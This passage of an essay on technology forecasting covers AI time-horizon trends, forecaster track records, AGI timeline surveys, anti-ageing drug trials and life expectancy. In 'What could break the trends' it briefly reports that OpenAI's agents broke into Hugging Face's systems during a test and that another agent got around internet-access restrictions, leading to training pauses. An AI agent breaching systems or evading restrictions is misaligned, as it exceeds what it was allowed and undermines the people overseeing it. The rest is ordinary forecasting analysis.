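All three trends fit METR's data reasonably well, but the longest time horizon they give is 22 times the shortest. As with the random-walk model of costs, an error in the estimated rate soon becomes the main source of error in the forecast. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. A forecaster could be almost certain that horizons will grow without knowing whether AI in late 2027 will handle a two-week project or a nine-month one.

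Part of the speed-up since 2024 may be temporary, which is one reason to prefer the slower rates. Developers began to use much more of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Because reinforcement learning started with a small share, the computing used for it can grow much faster than total computing, but only until it makes up a large part of the total.

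The early evidence favoured the fast rate, however. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while the 89-day trend implied about 9 hours by then and the 196-day trend about 7. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee, revisits the employee's own forecasts for the year, published on 14 January. About a month later they already looked much too conservative.

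METR's estimates also depend on its choice of tasks. When it replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

Long time horizons are the hardest to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The new set has 31 longer tasks, but METR had measured how long people take on only five of them and estimated the rest. Even if a model's results on the 31 tasks were independent, an observed success rate of 50% could easily reflect a true rate from about 32% to 68%. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate beyond the available tasks to estimate the length at which it would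 fail half the time.

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had just estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even the trend's lowest forecast for late 2027 is therefore in a range that METR can't yet measure. METR could check the forecasts by building enough long tasks, but timing people on a task that takes nine months is slow and expensive.

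### How forecasters have scored

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores are easier to grade than many old technology forecasts, because the questions are precise and the results come quickly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted these scores. The best model at the time scored about 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but a Google model had reached 50% by June 2022. On a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading pictures, however, progress was slightly slower than they predicted.

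In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The first results, scored in 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

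Across all the resolved questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. They were too optimistic about the cost of making hydrogen from renewable power, so their mistakes about AI did not simply reflect general caution about technology. But the AI questions were closely related, so one unexpectedly good generation of models could make several forecasts wrong at once.

Other forecasters expected too much. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027. When members of the group graded their own predictions for 2025, they concluded that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. On a benchmark of real software bugs, *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score was about 75%. At that pace,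 the progress the group expected in two years would take about three.

An error of a third is small compared with the errors in many of the old forecasts, and most of the scenario's readers had probably expected much slower progress. A year is too short to test the scenario's main claim, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, because the scenario has most of that acceleration happening later.

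Experts also disagree strongly with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI is to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less, so they can't all be well calibrated. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems, but the prize rules require at least two years of scrutiny before anyone can win.

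### AlphaFold 2

Benchmark scores can also stay almost flat for years and then jump. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence since the 1970s. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years where teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100, and regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

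For a decade, the best teams in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, rarely scored above 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold system scored about 59. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. The structural biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime.

The results before 2018 gave little reason to expect this. A forecaster who assumed that each later contest would repeat the 2018 gain of nearly 20 points would have predicted laboratory accuracy in 2022, only two years after it was reached. One jump is weak evidence for a new trend, but AI Impacts' study of past technologies found that sudden jumps often come with lasting changes in the rate of progress.

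The amount of computing used was also a poor guide to AlphaFold 2's success. The system needed far less than the large language models of the time, and it succeeded mainly because of a new design and the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already published. A forecaster could have known about the data but not the design, so AlphaFold 2 is a better example than GPT-3's arithmetic of an advance that no scaling law could have predicted. The surprise was much larger for biologists than for patients, because predicting a protein's shape is only an early step in finding a medicine.

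### When will AI match people at everything?

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that the data set was small. The pattern is still a reason to be suspicious of such predictions, because a forecaster can attract interest by predicting human-level AI in 20 years and may never have to answer for being wrong.

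AI Impacts has run larger and more systematic surveys since 2016, most recently *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In it, people who publish at leading AI conferences estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when all occupations could be automated. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the latest dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

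| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer in eight years, mostly between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. In fusion, by contrast, the expected date kept moving further away. If forecasters use their evidence well, their next revision should be about as likely to be later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress, though the first was only two years and the samples differed. The survey organisers published the latest results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old, so researchers may well expect an earlier date now.

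The dates in the two columns are 56 years apart, but they should be close, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. People appear to answer the two questions in different ways, and at least one of the dates can't be a considered forecast. Funders who saw only one of the questions would draw very different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

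The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, the median answer for the time until full automation of labour was 100 years, while the merged curve gave about 120 years.

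The respondents are also not typical of everyone who works on AI. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because they publish less at conferences. These researchers may know more about the newest models, but they may also have stronger reasons to believe in them.

Other groups give dates from 2028 to 2050, partly because they are forecasting different things.

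| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a typed conversation test and school-level exams, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder conversation test and expert exams, writes code, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
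| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Forecasts depend on how the milestone is defined. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the same community gives dates four years apart for two questions that define it differently. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. The Institute's milestone should be easier to reach than AI Impacts' because it leaves out physical work, yet the Institute's panels give later dates.

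The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, assume that the milestone is reached before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their median date of 2050 in effect means a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The date by which they would give even odds is later.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, about 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% that it could arrive within two years and 19% within three to five. Yet 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add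 up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents think both that AGI exists or could arrive within five years and that it needs a breakthrough. Most of them must expect a breakthrough within five years that they can't yet describe. The sample is small, but few funders would want to plan around such a forecast.

### What could break the trends

The growth in computing used to train AI models has to slow down eventually. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate a single model would cost more than $1 trillion by 2035, and it is hard to imagine any company paying that much. The supply of electricity or chips could limit growth sooner. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods would let progress continue after spending levels off, but probably more slowly. Forecasters can be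 confident that a limit exists without knowing when growth will reach it, as with the ceiling of an S-curve.

AI could accelerate its own progress by speeding up AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged after that point. AI researchers were already divided in 2016, when half of those surveyed thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was less than 40% likely to be broadly right, and 29% thought it more than 60% likely.

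How much AI speeds up research depends largely on the parts it doesn't speed up. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, but coding is only half the work. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If researchers spend the other half waiting for large experiments to run, faster coding won't shorten the wait. People who expect an explosion in AI progress think that AI will eventually take over or find ways around nearly all of these bottlenecks, while sceptics think that a few will remain. Past trends can't settle this, because AI had little effect on the speed of research for most of the period they cover.

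Trend lines also leave out decisions by companies and governments to slow down. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, and it shelved a model planned for October. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slower development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for it. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics described safety as an increasingly direct constraint on the leading models. Support among researchers makes further pauses more likely. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported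 a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

A short pause in progress changes a forecast less than the choice of trend does. On the 89-day trend, stopping all progress for two months would cut the two-year horizon from about 1,570 hours to 980. Stopping for a year would cut it to about 90, close to what the slowest trend gives without any pause. A pause at one company would have a smaller effect, because the trend follows the best model from any developer and competitors can keep working. A long pause by every leading developer would have a very large effect, but it would depend on agreements between companies and governments, and benchmark data contain almost no evidence about those.

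Pauses can also make progress harder to see, because public results may understate what exists when a company holds back a finished model. Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced systems for internal use. If they are right, outside forecasters will have the least data when AI may be having its greatest effect on research.

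## How far can medicines against ageing be foreseen?

No regulator has approved a drug for slowing ageing in people, so forecasters cannot extend past results as they do for AI. They can instead look at the steps any such drug has to pass. Someone proposes a mechanism, researchers test it in animals and then in people, and a company asks a regulator for approval. Researchers have recorded how often candidates succeed and how long they take at most of these steps.

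### Testing drugs on mice

Nobody knows how often the first step succeeds, because nobody counts the ideas that researchers abandon. That step can be slow. Scientists isolated rapamycin, a compound from soil bacteria on Easter Island, in the 1970s but did not report that it makes mice live longer until 2009.

The best record of the second step comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has run since 2004. Scientists propose compounds each year, and reviewers pick those with the strongest evidence. Three laboratories then give each compound to genetically varied mice under the same protocol and record when the mice die. For each sex, a typical test compares about 150 treated mice with about 300 untreated ones.

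The share of tested compounds that lengthen life in at least one sex has been fairly steady. It was 6 out of 30 in 2016, when some results were still to come (*Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist*), 8 out of 35 in 2022 (*Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*), and 14 out of 60 in 2025 (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*). A forecaster could therefore expect about a quarter of new compounds to work, without knowing which.

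Success rates in small batches differ a good deal from that figure. Strong and colleagues tested six more compounds, and three of them lengthened the median life of male mice by 5% to 9%. None helped females. They made twelve comparisons (six drugs in two sexes) without adjusting for the number, and only the halofuginone result would survive a strict adjustment. The next paper reported eleven tests and no gains, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow* (2026). If each test had a 25% chance of success, eleven failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time. But several of the tests were repeats at new doses or later starting ages, and some of the compounds had succeeded before. Mitoglitazone, one of the three successes of 2025, did not lengthen the lives of males this time and seemed to shorten those of females.

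The count also depends on the statistical test. Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues (2024), in *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test*, used a test that gives more weight to early deaths and found five further successes, including the diabetes drug metformin.

Lifespan studies take years even in mice. Untreated males in the 2021 group lived a median of 794 days, and the group's results came out in September 2025. Results for a compound that enters the program today probably won't be published until about 2030. Even if the compound helps mice, it may do nothing for people.

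### From the first volunteer to approval

Trials in people usually have three phases. In Phase I, researchers give a drug to a few dozen volunteers to see whether it is safe. In Phase II they look for signs that it helps patients, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people.

The success rates below are for 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The durations are medians for trials between 2000 and 2015, from Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018). The one year for regulatory review is the usual American timetable.

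| Step | Chance of passing | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 1.6 years |
| Phase II | 28% | 2.9 years |
| Phase III | 55% | 3.8 years |
| Regulatory review | 92% | About 1 year |
| All four | 6.7% | About 9 years, without gaps |

Other analyses give higher figures. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry study of 2006 to 2015 that put the overall rate at 9.6%. Wong and colleagues found nearly 14%, according to MIT Sloan (2018). Some of the gap is a real decline, but the two older studies cover overlapping years, so much of it must come from differences in method. Wong and colleagues traced each drug along its whole path and filled in phases that were missing from the databases.

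Any single drug will most likely fail, but the number of approvals from a large group of drugs is quite predictable. A company that starts developing 100 unrelated drugs, each with a 6.7% chance of success, should expect about seven approvals and will usually get between three and eleven.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, published in In Vivo, reports success rates ranging from 4.5% for lung disease to 19.1% for blood disorders. It attributes the differences partly to how well scientists understand each disease and whether they agree on how to measure improvement. Ageing research is weak on both, so the average rate probably overstates the chances of a drug aimed at ageing itself.

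### Measuring whether a drug slows ageing

The most convincing trial of such a drug would count deaths, which takes a long time or a lot of people. A standard approximation gives the number of deaths a trial must record to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

deaths needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate among people taking the drug, divided by the rate among those not taking it. If a drug cuts the death rate by 10%, *h* is 0.9. The table assumes a five-year trial in people of about 70, of whom 2% die each year without the drug.

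| Cut in death rate | Deaths needed | People needed | Same risk as someone younger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2,800 | About 31,000 | 1.2 years |
| 20% | About 630 | About 7,300 | 2.6 years |
| 50% | About 65 | About 900 | 8 years |

The last column uses the Gompertz law, a long-known pattern in which an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving someone's risk therefore gives them the risk of a person eight years younger. Proving a modest benefit takes a huge trial, but a small trial would quickly show a very large benefit.

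The usual way round this problem is to use a biomarker, a measurement that predicts what will happen later. Doctors accept lower LDL cholesterol as a sign that a drug will prevent heart attacks. Researchers have proposed many biomarkers for ageing, including clocks that estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Perri, French and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Consensus Statement on Biomarkers of Aging*, used a Delphi survey to agree on 14 measures for trials, from grip strength to DNA clocks. But no regulator accepts any of them as proof that a drug slows ageing.

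A biomarker that predicts death well can still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. In the 2000s, Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol that is associated with fewer heart attacks, by about 70%, but people who took it died at a higher rate than those who didn't. To validate a biomarker of ageing, researchers would need a treatment that both changes it and lengthens life, and they don't yet have one.

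Approval is a separate difficulty, because regulators approve drugs for named conditions and ageing isn't one. *A review of the biomedical innovations for healthy longevity* describes a round table where most participants wanted doctors to classify ageing as a disease, partly so that insurers could pay for treatment, but disagreed strongly about the medical and regulatory issues. The geneticist Nir Barzilai and his colleagues have designed a trial, called TAME, that doesn't depend on this classification. They would give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies and count several age-related diseases and deaths together. They proposed it about ten years ago and have struggled since to raise the money, because metformin is long out of patent and no company stands to profit.

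Drugs meant to lengthen life can be tested faster in dogs than in people, because dogs have shorter lives. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted that Loyal, a veterinary company, had shown a reasonable expectation that its drug would lengthen the lives of older dogs.

### Twenty candidates and one theory

Even if each drug has only an 8% chance of working, at least one success is likely when there are many candidates. If 20 such drugs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all fail is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the chance that at least one works is about 81%.

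The chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether the drugs are independent. Suppose all 20 rely on the same theory of ageing, which has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a 16% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none of them can work. Each drug still has an 8% chance overall and the expected number of successes is still 1.6, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.84²⁰), or about 48%. The next table shows the same 20 drugs spread over several unrelated theories, each with an even chance of being right.

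| How the 20 drugs are spread | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Fates fully independent | 81% |
| Four theories, five drugs each | 75% |
| Two theories, ten drugs each | 65% |
| One theory | 48% |

Developing more drugs hardly improves the chance of a success if they all depend on the same theory. If that theory had a 50% chance of being right, a hundred drugs based on it would have at most a 50% chance of producing a success, whereas a hundred drugs whose chances were independent would almost certainly produce at least one.

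Researchers have shared mistaken ideas about ageing before. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* recounts how single-cause theories became popular in the twentieth century, including the theory that ageing comes from oxidative stress, the damage done by reactive molecules that contain oxygen. If that were the main cause, antioxidant pills should have helped people live longer. A 2012 Cochrane review of 78 trials with nearly 300,000 participants found that they didn't, and that beta-carotene and vitamin E may have slightly raised death rates. Most researchers now think several connected processes are involved, which makes a shared error less likely but also makes it harder to know which process to treat first.

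Researchers don't agree on what ageing is. *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of participants at a 2022 conference on ageing. It received 103 responses, about 30% of them from professors and nearly half from postdocs and students. No answer to any question won a majority. About 30% defined ageing as a loss of function over time, while others described accumulating damage, a rising risk of death or a biological programme. When asked when ageing begins, 22% chose the age of 20, 18% an early stage of the embryo and 16.5% conception. *Lack of consensus on an aging biology paradigm*, an earlier survey of 37 scientists, found similar disagreement.

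Researchers who disagree will probably bet on different theories, which makes the 20 drugs' chances of success closer to independent. But the disagreement also suggests that most of the theories are wrong or incomplete, so 8% may be too high. Disagreement about definitions also makes it harder to know whether a drug has succeeded. In 2025, 160 researchers at a meeting in Singapore called for definitions of ageing based on physics and for models that predict what an intervention will do, according to *Foundations of Gerophysics*. This suggests that the field does not yet have a working scaling law.

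### Eroom's law

Drug development does have one long, steady trend, which is a decline in productivity. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. Jack Scannell and his colleagues described this in 2012 and called it Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises their paper. Halving at that rate implies a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years, which matches the figure for 1950 to 2010 in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*.

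Over the same decades, DNA sequencing and other tools of drug discovery became far cheaper. A forecast of the cost of new drugs based on the cost of sequencing would have been wrong by a factof thousands. One explanation Scannell and his colleagues offered is that a new drug has to be better than all the good old ones, which are now cheap.

Eroom's law has weakened since 2010, when approvals per dollar began to rise modestly, though it is unclear whether the change will last. In *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, Deloitte estimates that the largest drug companies' cost per late-stage drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about half after inflation. If Eroom's law had continued, costs would have tripled. The comparison is rough because Eroom's law counts approvals rather than late-stage drugs, but it suggests that development costs are still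 rising, though more slowly than before.

Deloitte estimates that the companies' expected return on research also rose, from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025, though the 2025 figure is only 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed more than 80,000 trials, concluded that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive".

Drug approvals over the next few years are relatively easy to foresee because the drugs are already in trials. The FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Approvals in the 2030s look less certain. Companies added 32% fewer drugs to their pipelines over five years while their research spending rose by 45%, so each new entry cost about twice as much (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). They may be choosing better drugs,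 but it will take most of a decade to find out.

### The record for life expectancy

The other long trend, in life expectancy, is more encouraging. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, tracks the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. This record rose almost linearly, by about 2.4 years per decade, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly published limits to life expectancy, and the record passed each one, on average five years after publication. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

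Extrapolating the past trend in women's record life expectancy was an excellent baseline forecast in 2002, but it has done badly since. Extending the trend from 2000 gives a record of about 90 years for 2024. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.1 years in 2024, a gain of only about one year per decade since 2000. Women in Hong Kong live roughly a year longer, but that is still below the forecast.

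S. Jay Olshansky, an American demographer, has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is nearing a limit. In 2024, he and his colleagues studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. Gains had slowed almost everywhere, and they thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men in any country would reach 100 this century unless someone learns to slow ageing.

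These figures are based on the death rates of a given year, which can be a poor guide to how long people born in that year will live. A 2025 study by José Andrade and colleagues estimated life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. It rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, and was forecast to rise by two and a half to three and a half months with each birth year from 1939 to 2000. More than half of the slowdown arose because deaths before the age of five had already become so rare that reducing them further could add little to life expectancy.

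Gains in life expectancy slowed in large part because most of the early ones came from saving children, while later ones have to come from keeping old people alive, which is a different problem. Olshansky's forecast could still be wrong, since it assumes that no medicine against ageing arrives. Extending the past trend in a straight line makes the same assumption, so neither forecast is evidence about a treatment nobody has used.

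### What had reached people by 2026

Some treatments have reached human trials, with mixed results. In 2019 an immune treatment for older people, based on the same pathway as rapamycin, failed in Phase III. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology's first drug to clear senescent (worn-out) cells did no better than a placebo for knee arthritis. Fight Aging! reports that alpha-ketoglutarate, a supplement that had extended the lives of mice in earlier work, failed in both a human trial and the mouse program.

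The most novel trial began in June 2026 and uses partial reprogramming, which tries to make old cells behave like young ones without turning them into stem cells. In 2006 the scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins could turn an adult cell into something like a stem cell. Life Biosciences, a Boston company, has now injected genes for three of these proteins into the eye of a patient with glaucoma (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The patient takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on. Fewer than 20 patients will take part, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026).

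This first injection came 20 years after Yamanaka's discovery. The trial mainly tests safety, since cells reprogrammed too far can become cancerous, as Husain explains in *It finally happened*. It might restore some sight, but it can't show that anyone will live longer, because it treats one eye and includes only 20 people. Husain's headline calls the treatment the world's first anti-ageing gene therapy, which is likely to make the field look closer to its goal than it is.

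### Grading the dated predictions

Aubrey de Grey, a British biogerontologist, coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). He meant the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey (2007) argues that this doesn't require a perfect cure, because therapies giving middle-aged people 30 extra healthy years would give researchers enough time to develop the next ones.

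Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age. To keep that risk level, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year for as long as the person lived. In long-lived countries, death rates among old people have fallen by roughly 1% to 2% a year.

De Grey has given dates in several interviews. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he expected a 50-50 chance in 20 to 25 years, but called the timeframe "extraordinarily speculative". In the late 2010s, in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation*, he gave about a 50% chance by 2035. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance by 2036, according to *Defeating Aging by 2036* from SENS Research Foundation, the charity where he was then chief scientist.

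| Who and when | Prediction | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| De Grey, 2004 | All the needed repairs working in mice in about 10 years, in people perhaps 10 years later | Missed |
| De Grey, late 2010s | Many rejuvenating therapies work in trials within five years | Missed |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Escape velocity within 10 years | Missed |
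| Kurzweil, 2016 | Escape velocity by 2029 | Open, very unlikely |

De Grey's main forecast has held up better than those for fusion, since its date has stayed in the mid-2030s. But he gave it a 50% chance, so it will be hard to call right or wrong. His intermediate predictions are easier to test, and they failed. The one he made in a 2004 article for the BBC required mice to have all their main age-related damage repaired by about 2014. The Interventions Testing Program's best result so far is a roughly 30% increase in median lifespan, from combining rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug. De Grey has often made his dates depend on funding, and his supporters can fairly say that the money never came.

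Kurzweil's original date was 2011. American life expectancy was about 79 that year and about 79 again in 2024. For the 2029 prediction to come true, people would have to be taking a series of powerful new drugs within three years, and those drugs would already need to be in late trials.

The 2036 date would also be very hard to meet. A treatment that starts in mice now needs about four years there and about nine in people, so it would be ready in 2039 or 2040 if there were no delays. The treatments that would bring escape velocity by 2036 would therefore have to be in people already, and most would have to succeed, which is a higher rate than usual.

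Other forecasters are generally more cautious. In the 2022 survey, 30 of the 103 researchers disagreed that average lifespan in developed countries would rise by at least 10 years within 20 years, and slightly more agreed. Such a rise would mean a gain of half a year per year, twice the pace Oeppen and Vaupel found. Professors were more doubtful than students and postdocs, either because they know more or have been disappointed more often. In 2000 Olshansky bet the biologist Steven Austad that nobody then alive would reach 150 by 2150. This bet and similar questions on forecasting websites share a weakness, since people who forecast correctly are unlikely to live long enough to collect.

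### Which steps could AI shorten?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and listed a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results. Whether that is plausible depends on which research steps AI can speed up.

The evidence is best for designing molecules. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to pick targets and design drugs, reported in 2025 that its treatment for a fatal lung disease had improved patients' breathing in a Phase II trial. The result is promising, but the trial had only 71 people. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. The AI group's drugs passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for its peers, and did about as well as theirs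 in Phase II. Too few of the AI group's drugs had reached Phase III to draw conclusions. The sample was small, and most of the companies used AI to design molecules for targets that biologists already knew.

Suppose AI raised the Phase I success rate for every drug from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else. The chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 10.6%, so the same effort would produce many more drugs, but none would arrive sooner. The time saved would come from faster discovery. If finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes five years, and trials and review take nine, cutting the first stage to one year would shorten the total from 14 years to 10.

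Phase II, where most drugs fail, is harder because the usual cause of failure there is a wrong idea about the disease. AI might help find better ideas, and AlphaFold is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But if every company trains its models on the same literature, they could all settle on the same mistaken theory, and the 20 drugs would again succeed or fail together.

Mouse lifespan tests and Phase III trials mostly consist of waiting. Roland reports that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, which he attributes partly to slow recruitment and longer gaps between trials. Software could plausibly help with both, but the industry's totals show no sign of this yet. Deloitte's review found that every edition since 2010 had named some technology that would rescue productivity, and that each technology took longer to help than its supporters expected.

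Amodei's best argument is that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little. The covid vaccines went from design to approval in under a year because they prevented about 95% of cases of a common illness, so their trials produced clear results quickly. The table of deaths above supports him, since a trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need about 900 people instead of 31,000. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will find drugs with effects that large. No drug tested against ageing in people has come close so far, though no trial of an AI-designed one has run long enough to show whether it could.

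A trusted biomarker would shorten trials more than anything else on this list. AI is good at finding patterns in blood samples and health records, so it may well improve on current ageing clocks. Researchers would still have to show that drugs which lower the age a clock measures also make people live longer, and for the first such drug they would have to do that by counting deaths in a trial.

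## Why are some technologies easier to foresee than others?

One common explanation for why some technologies are easier to forecast is that their developers get faster feedback. A solar cell maker can often test a new version within weeks, while each test of an ageing intervention in mice takes about four years, and a drug that passes then needs nearly a decade of trials. Other explanations are that some technologies come in small units, have parts that don't interfere with each other, improve reliably when people spend more, or have a measure of performance that stays the same. But some of these features mainly make a technology improve faster, which does not always make it easier to forecast.

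### Fast progress and predictable progress

A field improves quickly if its drift is large, and is predictable if its volatility is low. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility tends to rise with the rate of improvement, so a feature that speeds up a field may also make its forecasts less precise.

Two fields with the same average rate can also differ in how evenly they progress. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracks 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million product listings from distributors of electronic components. It counts an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% between one year with enough data and the next. About 78% of advances lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average.

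Some of that concentration comes from the method. Every period starts with a year chosen for its large gain, so the first year would look important even if gains were random. But the jumps matter to a forecaster, who may know a component's average rate of progress without knowing which year will bring the next advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong found, using 204 capabilities, that data on competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not improve on forecasts from the history of the best products alone.

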